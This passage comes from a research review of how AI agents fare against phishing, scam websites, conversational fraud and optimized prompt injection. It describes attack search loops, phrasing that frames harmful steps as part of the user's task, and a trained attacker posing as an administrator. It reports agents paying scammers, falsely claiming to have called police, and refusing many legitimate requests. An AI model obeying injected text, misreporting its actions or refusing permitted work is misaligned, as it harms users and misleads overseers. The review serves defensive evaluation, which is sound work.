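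All this is consistent with low-effort, automated attempts. But the decoys used fixed replies or simple rules instead of a language model, so an attacker trying to refine a prompt by trial and error would have learned nothing and had no reason to stay. Elzer and colleagues also saw no indirect prompt injection, which is unsurprising because the decoys didn't read web pages or emails. Their data are therefore useful for studying who looks for unprotected servers, but are weak evidence about who attacks agents.

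### What a search for known phrases leaves out

A phrase search is good at finding low-effort, machine-directed attacks. It will usually miss machine-directed text that an attacker found by automated search, because such text is often meaningless to people and may not contain a familiar command. It will also miss naturalistic attacks, however much effort went into them, because they contain no command addressed to a machine.

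Of the two sites Zscaler described, the fake DeBank site told models to ignore earlier directions, so a phrase search could find it. The software site, the one that got models to pay, presented the payment as the solution to an error, so a search for override commands could easily miss it.

The same problem affects some of Khodayari and colleagues' results. They found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task directly, and they suggest defenders should concentrate on this pattern. But most of their search phrases described that pattern or similar ones, so the search could hardly have found anything else. Their finding that a few templates dominate is somewhat more reliable, because the search phrases didn't determine the text after the command. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and say they don't know how many attacks of other kinds exist.

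We can't fix this by correcting for detection rates, which works for crime data. A phrase search has almost no chance of detecting natural-looking attacks and finds none, so the true number could be anything.

A second gap is that the scans covered only public web pages. Common Crawl leaves out sites that require a login and most major social media, and it contains no private email, chat messages or shared company documents. These are the places where a criminal can target a particular user's agent. A malicious site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl. The scans would also have missed injections in images and most of those in languages other than English.

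The evidence therefore supports some parts of the argument from ordinary crime better than others. It shows that low-effort attacks on AI systems exist in large numbers and that people copy them. It can't show that such attacks are the majority, because nobody has searched for the other kinds as thoroughly. The choice of search phrases largely explains why the web scans seem to show that attackers have stopped writing for human readers. The résumés and the software site suggest instead that attackers make false claims that would also work on a person.

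### The missing incident records

Investigators would get better evidence by starting from what agents did instead of from the attackers' texts. If an agent makes a payment that its user didn't want, an investigator could search everything the agent had read and find the cause, whatever its wording. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected the views of 23 experts, recommend recording an agent's messages, tool use, and memory reads and writes.

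They found no reporting standard for security incidents involving AI agents. They also note that few attacks have been documented compared with the large academic literature, but without a standard it is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from a lack of attacks and how much from a lack of reporting. For the total number of AI incidents, they use the OECD's monitor, which also reported losses that Zscaler had not established.

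Operators may not keep even good logs long enough to trace an attack. EU law requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually alters an agent's memory could go unnoticed for longer than that, and by then the operator might have deleted the entries that showed how the attack began.

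## How agents respond to ordinary scams and phishing

Experiments can fill some gaps in incident records because researchers control the attack and can log everything the agent does. Several teams have tested agents on frauds that people also face, including phishing emails, fake shops, deceptive pop-ups and long conversations with an impostor. The results vary greatly with the type of fraud.

### Old phishing emails

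Tan and colleagues gave their inbox assistant one email at a time and measured two rates. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. The compliance rate is the share for which it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. The detection rate therefore includes phishing emails that the agent archives because they look unimportant, and a harmless reply to a phishing email counts toward neither rate.

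In tests on phishing emails from public collections, six agents, each running on a different model, all detected every email and complied with none.

The newest of those collections, CEAS-08, dates from 2008, and researchers compiled several of them to test spam filters. The emails have been online for so long that they may be in the models' training data. Even if they aren't, a test on which every agent gets a perfect score doesn't show which agents are stronger.

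Freshly written emails were only a little harder for the agents to catch. Tan and colleagues had a language model write them from basic instructions that didn't include advice on avoiding detection. The agents caught between 75% and 100% of the emails, and no agent complied with more than one.

### Emails refined against each agent

Refining the instructions by trial and error had a much larger effect. Tan and colleagues summarize the results in a susceptibility score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse:

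susceptibility = 0.5 × (1 − D) + 0.3 × C + 0.2 × (1 − F₁).

D is the detection rate and C is the compliance rate. F₁ is a standard measure of accuracy. It falls when the agent misses phishing emails or treats harmless ones as phishing.

| Agent's model | Susceptibility, before → after | Detection | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.12 → 0.95 | 92% → 0% | 8% → 83% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 → 0.74 | 75% → 17% | 8% → 58% |
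| Grok-4.20 | 0.15 → 0.65 | 83% → 17% | 0% → 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 → 0.41 | 100% → 45% | 0% → 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.05 → 0.06 | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |

The emails stayed realistic throughout because their average realism score from the judging model had to be at least 0.70 out of 1. A person might have chosen a different threshold.

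An agent can score high without doing much harm. One that missed every phishing email but complied with none would score 0.70. Grok's 0.65 and GPT-5.4's 0.41 come mostly from missed emails, since Grok complied with 3 of 12 and GPT-5.4 with 1 of 11.

The scores after refinement are probably somewhat inflated. The search ran for 25 rounds, each with a new batch of about 20 emails, 11 or 12 of them phishing. The table shows each agent's worst round, and with so few emails per round, some of that poor performance is bad luck.

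A dozen emails are also too few to show that an agent is safe, because an agent that complies with none of 12 could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 22%. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 5 is stronger, because it also caught every email that Tan and colleagues had refined against the other five agents. Catching all of these emails, about 70 in total, would put its true compliance rate for such emails below about 4%.

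Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse on emails meant for other agents. It missed four of the 11 emails refined against Qwen and complied with two. The search against Gemini had apparently failed to find an existing weakness.

Tan and colleagues also tested the emails on nine agents that they had not used in the search. Five of them, including agents running on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, had average scores of about 0.10 or less. The other four, running on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max, averaged above 0.50. One batch of emails came from general instructions that drew on all six searches. Each of the four high-scoring agents caught at most one of its 11 phishing emails and complied with at least five. Qwen-Max complied with ten.

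Fooling the weakest agents took very little refinement. The search against Claude Sonnet 5 added only two lines to the original instructions, yet Qwen-Max complied with 10 of the 12 resulting phishing emails. A scammer could make an edit of that size by hand in a few minutes. Refinement made more difference to GPT-5.4, which caught every email from the original instructions but fewer than half after the search.

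Many of the refined emails in the test mention meetings or support tickets that never existed. The agents couldn't check because the test gave them no calendar or other messages, which would help a real agent. The test also leaves out the work a real attacker would have to do to learn about the recipient's actual projects and write an equally convincing email.

### Which kinds of persuasion work

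In 180 tests, agents missed 51 phishing emails and complied with 21. The refined emails worked best when the request looked like the next step in work already under way. This framing had a correlation of 0.24 with missed emails and 0.14 with compliance. Agents handled urgent emails more safely, with correlations of −0.20 for missed emails and −0.15 for compliance. They also caught emails that appealed to authority more often, with a correlation of −0.15 for missed emails.

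These correlations are weak and may partly reflect differences between the agents, because they combine emails from searches against different agents. Tan and colleagues got better evidence by changing the general instructions and retesting two agents. GPT-5.4 missed nine of 12 emails from the original instructions, five from a version without the ongoing-work framing, and none from a version with authority and urgency in its place. Gemini 3.5 Flash missed four, one and none, respectively.

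Web agents have a similar weakness. *When Bots Take the Bait* describes tests of five open-source agents against an attack called AgentBait, which puts a deceptive pop-up or form field on a page the agent is using. The 500 tasks covered shopping, job applications, travel, surveys and email. Each attack tried to make the agent grant a permission, download a file, or give out personal or financial details.

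The attacks succeeded in 67.5% of tasks. The success rate was 76.0% when the page presented the request as part of the task and 62.6% when it relied on urgency. All five agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the overall rate is weak evidence about current agents.

Many of the attacks needed no persuasion. In one experiment, the user asked the agent to register for a course, and the form contained an extra, harmful step. When the page had no added text, agents completed that step 55.0% of the time. The rate rose to 78.4% when the page said the step was needed for the registration, and fell to 48.4% when the page named a different course.

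The two studies have conflicting results on authority. On the web pages, requests that seemed to come from a trusted source succeeded 75.8% of the time, and removing words such as "official" and "government" lowered the success rate by 14.3%. Newer models may have learned to treat such words as a warning sign. The web study's "trusted source" category is also much broader than orders from someone senior, since it includes messages from a colleague's real address.

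Most of these attacks appeared on simplified pages built for testing. On 104 pages copied from real websites, the success rate was 12.4% lower, mainly because the agents got lost or crashed more often. When an agent either complied or explicitly refused, it complied more than 70% of the time.

### Recognizing fraud and acting on it

Meller says in Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* that every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar for scam websites in *ScamWorld*. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, such as fake shops and investment platforms, along with 53 legitimate ones, and tested agents running on six recent models. When asked whether a site was a scam, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites on average.

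The agents did worse when the user simply gave them a task to do on the site. On average, they stopped and warned the user in 75% of cases. They took the harmful final step, such as making a payment, in between 11% of cases (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 35% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). They were more likely to make payments than to give out passwords or cryptocurrency wallet details.

Some agents noticed the problem and went ahead anyway. One agent sent a $150 deposit to a private owner even though the site stated that the money would not count towards the rental. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the user's request as permission to accept whatever terms the site imposed.

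Fake shops are level 1 on the effort scale, so even low-effort fraud fools some recent agents. The true rates may be higher, because Wu and colleagues made sure that every scam site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and they had to add that sign themselves on about half the sites. A real site may show no such sign until the victim has paid.

1Password's benchmark, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), shows the same gap between recognizing a scam and avoiding it. Meller reports results for eight models on its 30 workplace scenarios, with average safety scores ranging from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. In the scenario with the copied Microsoft 365 page, even Opus entered the user's real password before warning that the address was fake.

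A low safety score does not necessarily mean a high attack success rate, because some scenarios involve no deception. In one scenario, which every model failed, the user asked the agent to forward a colleague's meeting notes that contained passwords. This failure is a careless leak and does not measure resistance to scams.

1Password then gave the models about 1,200 words of general security advice. Their scores rose to between 95% and 99%, and the number of critical failures, such as leaked passwords, fell from 287 to 10 across three runs of each model. But the company wrote both the advice and the scenarios, and they match closely in places. For example, the advice includes how to read a web address before opening it, which Opus had failed to do. The improvement could be smaller on scams the advice doesn't cover.

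### Live conversation

In many of the frauds that cost people most, the scammer talks to the victim and adapts. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of attack. Its 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, draw on real fraud cases and advice from anti-fraud specialists. The agent manages a simulated user's messages, payments and accounts. GPT-5.4 plays the scammer, who might pretend to be the user's mother, for example, and who changes approach when the agent refuses.

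The scammer can only send messages, so the attack is technically simple. It succeeds if the agent sends money or gives away sensitive information. In the Chinese tasks, success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. In the English tasks, which He and colleagues didn't run on GPT-6, the rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The agents fell for scams at these rates even though their standard instructions told them to verify suspicious requests.

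SEA has its own four difficulty levels, which have nothing to do with the effort scale. They depend on how much the scammer knows and whether the agent can check the story:

- **L1:** The scammer knows almost nothing about the user, and the agent can call relatives, who truthfully deny the story.
- **L2:** The scammer also knows some basic facts about the family.
- **L3:** The scammer has detailed records, such as medical results, and the agent can't reach anyone to check.
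- **L4:** Accomplices have taken over the relatives' phones and accounts, and confirm the story.

Success rates rose sharply at L3, but ordinary scammers can rarely make a whole family unreachable, let alone answer the family's phones. Since L3 and L4 make up half the tasks, the averages probably overstate how often an ordinary scam would work.

Agents rarely checked the story even when they could. In the Chinese tasks, they verified an average of 14.5% of the claims they could check. Some said they had called the police when they had not. Checking could also backfire at L4. In one conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources, believed the accomplices and sent $6,550 in six payments.

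In He et al.'s study, human designers spent about an hour planning each task. Against Qwen3-8B, their Chinese tasks succeeded 84.3% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the best set planned by a language model. The model's plans tended to ask for too much money too soon or mention facts that didn't fit the user. An hour is a lot of work for one attempt, but a scammer could reuse much of a good plan.

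Six agents tie with perfect scores on the old mass phishing emails, but a patient conversation that needs no technical skill succeeds about five times as often against the weakest model in SEA as against the strongest. Attacker effort explains only part of this contrast, because agents' results also differ on the scam websites, whose text never changes. Unlike the old emails, these websites are recent and make the harmful step part of what the user asked for.

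Newer models also differ in how well they resist scams carried out through conversation. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to 608 tasks in which the scammer can also send forged images, documents, videos and websites. The scammer's success rate ranged from 7.1% against Claude Opus 5 to 34.5% against GPT-5.6-Sol. Across all seven models, the rate rose from 16.3% at the easiest level to 27.4% at the hardest.

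In a comparison on 86 of the L3 scenarios, forged material raised the scammers' average success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, even though agents checked more of their claims. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, paid for a family trip after finding that a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, all supplied by the scammer, agreed with each other. The 86 scenarios were unusually favourable to forgery, since the success rate across all the L3 tasks was only 19.9% with forged material included.

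### Scams with injected commands

He et al. ran every SEA task a second time with prompt injection added to the scammer's messages. They used simple injections, such as an order to ignore safety rules and make the transfer at once, and did no automated search. The table shows the attack success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Chinese, scam only | Chinese, with injection | English, scam only | English, with injection |
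|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 16.3% | 70.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Injection had opposite effects on two of the strongest models. In Chinese, it cut the success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 35.0% to 15.6%, and He and colleagues suggest that the commands alerted the model to the attack. Against GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8%. The added command took almost no effort, so this increase comes from the form of the attack rather than from extra work by the attacker. A test that used only natural-looking scams would have ranked GPT-5.4 as more resistant than Opus, but adding injection would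 have reversed the order.

He and colleagues go further than their data when they conclude that resistance to scams and resistance to injection are independent abilities. Across the 11 models in the Chinese tasks, the success rates of plain scams and of scams combined with injection have a correlation of about 0.65, so models that were weak against one tended to be weak against the other. Some correlation is expected because the combined attack includes the scam.

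Injection lowered the average loss per Chinese task for nine of the 11 models, including some that it made easier to attack. For Kimi-2.5, the success rate rose from 36.2% to 66.2% while the average loss fell from ¥864 to ¥577. Blunt commands seem to have cut short the gradual escalation that led to the largest payments.

With five explicit safety rules, such as verifying who is asking before any transfer, only 0.6% of plain scams against GPT-5.4 in Chinese succeeded, or one task in 160. When the scams were combined with injection, 45.0% still succeeded. The rules were less effective in English, where 16.3% of plain scams succeeded and the success rate of scams combined with injection barely fell, from 72.5% to 70.6%. Testing the rules only on plain scams in Chinese would have made them seem much more effective than they were.

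In Multimodal-SEA's Chinese tasks, similar rules cut the success rate of attacks on a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, from 34.8% to 10.8%. However, the share of forged items that the model failed to identify rose from 50.4% to 63.5%.

### Refusing legitimate requests

An agent can resist scams just by refusing most requests for money. To check for this, He and colleagues gave the agents harmless versions of the SEA tasks, in which a real contact asked for something reasonable and anyone the agent called would confirm it. GPT-5.4 completed only 27.5% of the Chinese requests and refused 45.0%, or 55.0% with the safety rules. Much of its apparent resistance to plain scams is therefore a general reluctance to grant requests.

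Claude Opus 5, which had the lowest attack success rate in Multimodal-SEA, refused 32.1% of legitimate requests even though verification had confirmed them. In SEA, Seed-2.0 completed every legitimate request without verifying any of them first, but it also fell for most of the scams.

Agents can resist scams without giving up this much useful work. The safety rules cut the success rate of Chinese-language scams against GLM-5 from 61.8% to 36.9%, and the model still completed 90.0% of legitimate requests, most of them after checking. He et al. also trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks and harmless requests. The success rate of plain scams in Chinese fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, while the model completed 87.5% of legitimate requests and refused 5.0%.

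## How agents respond to optimized attacks

Researchers had not refined the commands they added to the SEA scams, but an attacker at level 4 of the effort scale revises a text until the agent obeys it. Many agents that block nearly every known attack fail against texts revised this way. How often they fail depends on how many tries and what feedback the attacker gets.

### How the search works

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes optimized attacks as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes some texts, scores what the agent does with each, selects the most promising, and updates how it generates new ones. Suppose the goal is to make an email assistant send a file to a stranger. The assistant ignores one text, but another gets it to open the file without sending it. The second text scores higher, so the next round builds on it. If the score recorded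 only success or failure, the attacker would have to guess until something worked, so Nasr and colleagues had a language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10 in their own search.

Gradient methods need access to the model's internals. The best known, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), calculates which word fragments to swap. In its original form, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 fragments. This effort doesn't seem worthwhile against agents. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that GCG succeeded in about 24% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, while a search led by a language model succeeded in about 45%. Swapping fragments at random worked at least as well as following the gradient.

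A search led by a language model needs only the agent's responses. The attacking model writes a text, reads what the agent did and revises the text. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* distinguishes searches that can also use the target's probability scores (how likely it was to produce each word) from those that can use only its text. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, a search led by a language model took about 0.6 hours on average against a single task, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on one high-end graphics processor.

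A third approach trains the attacking model itself, adjusting its parameters whenever an attack works. The largest example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, whose training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production GPT-5 model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red trained against a varied group of models while they learned to resist it. Early in training it wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions, but it later learned to imitate the target's reasoning so that the target treated the attacker's plan as its own.

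People can run the same loop by hand. In competitions, hundreds of people try this, usually for prize money, and they have produced some of the most effective attacks.

### From static tests to searches

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. A test is saturated once its attacks stop working, and static prompt injections had reached that point for some models but not all. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that a standard static attack still succeeded in 30% of scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence, and in none against GPT-5 Mini.

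They then attacked twelve published defences. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these, but their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the twelve protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and two others were tested without tools. They tested the remaining eight in AgentDojo, a simulated office and travel environment where agents use tools such as email and calendars. The table shows results for seven of these eight and for an agent with no defence, on 80 scenarios with up to 800 queries per scenario.

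| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static → search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, static → search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 13 | 0% → 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 14 | 0% → 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 14 | 0% → 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 30 | 0% → 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 46 | 0% → 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 21 | 0% → 75% | 45 |
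| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 22 | 0% → 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 20 | 0% → 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defenses are filters that look for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls.

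The static attack never succeeds against GPT-5 Mini in any row, so it can't show whether any of these defences helped. Under the search, Spotlighting and PIGuard appear to help, while Protect AI's filter and PromptGuard don't. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%.

Successful searches needed few queries. The highest median was 110, excluding scenarios that the search never solved, and most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Keeping the defence secret helped only a little. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

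Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

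### What the Gray Swan contests measured

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs larger contests. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an early one in which participants caused about one violation of an agent's rules in every 25 chats. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, limited to prompt injection, in which 464 people competed for a share of $40,000. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. To count as a success, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final reply.

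In the contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look far lower than those of Nasr and colleagues mainly because they count every attempt, and most attempts came from people who were still experimenting. Nasr and colleagues instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. By that measure, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37 scenarios that the contest counted, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 (35%).

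Opus's failures were also concentrated in fewer scenarios than chance would produce. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts (0.5%) succeeded, and if those successes had fallen at random across the 37 scenarios, about 80% of the scenarios would have had at least one. Some tasks held up under hundreds of attempts, while others were much weaker. An attacker who can choose the task therefore has better odds than the 0.5% average.

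Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants knew more than real attackers usually would. That bound holds only if attackers are no better than the participants. When Wallace and colleagues reused the contest's scenarios against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in far more of them than people had. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and better when it could test its attempts.

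Newer models resist the contest's attacks much better. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 resisted all but one of the contest's human-written attacks, and the scoring had wrongly counted that one as a success.

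Transferred attacks are static, so these scores show that the new models resist texts that beat older ones, but not whether they would resist attacks found by a new search. When GPT-Red could search against GPT-5.6 in the same scenarios, it still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks, depending on the set.

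### Agent swarms

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the single attacking model with a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each team starts from a different strategy. The agents post notes on a shared whiteboard and can see the best texts found so far. Each agent may test 20 texts, for a total of 320 per scenario.

The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the swarm succeeded, first with a weaker model running all the attacking agents and then with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

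| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

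The number of tries matters most for the strongest target. Roughly doubling it raised the attack success rate against Gemini 4 Argon from 13% to 34%, so a test that stopped at 150 tries would have made the model look much safer. Even the weaker attacker succeeded almost every time against the three open-weight models at the bottom of the table.

Stronger attacking models succeeded more often, but most of the increase came from Argon. Averaged over all seven targets, success at 150 tries was 58% with Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash as the attacker, 61% with 3.8 Flash and 77% with Argon. Hofer and colleagues also found that a stronger attacker helped in an experiment where they changed only the attacking model. Searches for a single text that would work across many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of trials with GPT-5 Mini as the attacker and 4.7% with GPT-5.

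The swarm study's percentages are a poor forecast of real harm because the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the agent was booking a tutoring session. A model that would do this might still refuse to send money. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model follows a stranger's instructions at all, separately from whether it recognizes danger. They argue that attackers could chain harmless steps into a harmful sequence, but they didn't test such chains.

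In the main set-up, they also turned off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models. They ran a smaller test with those defences on, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios, most of which have openly malicious goals, and allowing 25 queries for each. With GLM-5.3 as the attacker, the search succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios, or 7.5%, compared with about 89% for the same pairing in the main set-up with 150 tries. The goals, defences, scenarios and number of tries all differed between the two tests, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

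### Practising on a different model

An attacker who can't test texts on the target might develop them on a similar model. Hofer and colleagues took GCG attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Between 22% and 36% of the attacks still worked on larger Qwen models. Fewer than 2% worked on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

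This is good evidence that a small open model is a bad stand-in for a leading commercial one, at least for gradient attacks. But it comes from one source model with about four billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about attacks developed on a stronger model. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks transferred well from strong models to weak ones and badly in the other direction. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus.

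GPT-5 was still vulnerable to direct attack, even though transferred attacks had failed. When Hofer and colleagues searched for attacks directly against it, using only its responses, about 5% of trials succeeded. Over four separate runs, the search for a widely usable text produced at least one success against GPT-5 on 30% of the 80 task pairs (an ordinary request combined with an attacker's goal). The texts never succeeded against GPT-5 on travel tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had left out of the search.

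### Optimized texts that resemble ordinary work

Blunt claims of authority often hijacked Qwen3-4B on the first attempt but rarely worked on GPT-5. The texts that did work on GPT-5 fitted the user's task. Some looked like the payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to handle, and others presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

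Other searches produced similar texts. Several that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like notes about company procedure. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon was better than weaker attackers at making the unwanted action look necessary for the user's task, and at describing it in words that didn't arouse suspicion. Phishing emails refined against inbox assistants also did best when they looked like the next step in existing work.

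Better defences may therefore make some optimized attacks more naturalistic. But many of these texts still mention an assistant or a tool by name, which would look odd to a person. GPT-Red's imitation of a model's private reasoning would be even less likely to persuade a human victim.

### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Developers often train an agent on attacks found by a search, but a larger collection of attacks doesn't always make the agent safer. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two trained attackers against Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded in 69% of practice tasks and RL-Hammer in 33%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that they produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks, respectively. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each collection. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in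 up to 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other.

The likely reason is that training rewards an attacker for repeating any trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same idea. Wallace and colleagues saw similar repetition when they trained an attacker against a single model, and reduced it by using many models.

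The experiment was small, with the two percentages representing 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and He, Wang and colleagues had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. These results are enough to doubt that a count of successful attacks shows how thoroughly a developer has tested an agent.

Collections written by people can have the same problem. In the Gray Swan contest, 63 nearly identical texts, all from one person or a handful of people, worked across 21 scenarios and nine models, and each counted as a separate success.

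Most published defences have faced even less varied attacks. Wang and colleagues warn that testing defences mainly on simple templates creates a false sense of security, now that many attack papers use automated search. The results of Nasr and colleagues show how much such tests can overstate security. Some companies now test against adaptive attacks. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks with 200 attempts per scenario, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

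### Whether a real attacker would have the same access

Wang and colleagues also found that nine of the 37 attack papers they surveyed assumed access to the model's internals. The other 28 did not, so most academic attacks are at least possible against a commercial service. The main experiments still differ in how much they give the attacker.

| Experiment | What the attacker sees | Trials | Would an outsider have this? |
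|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, search | The agent's output, plus confidence scores from filters | Up to 800 per scenario | Mostly, by rebuilding the system or using an account on it |
| Hofer and colleagues, GCG | The model's internals | 800 steps of 256 candidates | Only for open-weight models |
| Hofer and colleagues, search | The agent's replies and tool calls | Up to five rounds of revision, in four runs | Yes, but rarely the details of the user's task |
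| Dziemian and colleagues | The conversation so far and the agent's response | About 272,000 in total | Rarely the conversation |
| Wallace and colleagues | The user's latest message, often with probability scores | A limited number of queries | Probability scores are unlikely |
| Kurakin and colleagues | The agent's actions and a score for partial success | 150 or 320 per scenario | Only with a close copy of the agent |

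An attacker who subscribes to the same agent can run a few hundred trials on their own account, watch what the agent does and write their own rule for scoring the attempts, though the provider may notice and close the account. Access to the model's private reasoning is harder to get, but it makes attacks more successful. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, its success rate at 150 tries was 39% with access to the target's reasoning and 27% without it.

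A bigger obstacle is that an attacker rarely knows what task a stranger's agent will be doing when it opens the attacker's message. The searches for texts that work across many tasks are closer to this situation, and against GPT-5 they did about as well as searches tailored to one task.

Attackers also need a capable model that will cooperate. In Hofer and colleagues' early tests with GPT-5 Mini as the attacker, refusals and empty answers made up about 47% of the outcomes when the search found no working attack. Changes to the instructions and scoring cut this to 23%. OpenAI's researchers did not have this problem, but no criminal group is likely to match the computing power behind GPT-Red. The swarm, however, doesn't depend on a private model. With the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as attackers, it succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in about 3% of scenarios, compared with 13% when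 Argon attacked itself.

Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, along with a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The stakes were low, and the target's owner supplied the description. But GPT-Red did its trial and error on the simulation, so the operator of a real target would not have seen it.

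## Whether past attacks on people predict attacks on agents

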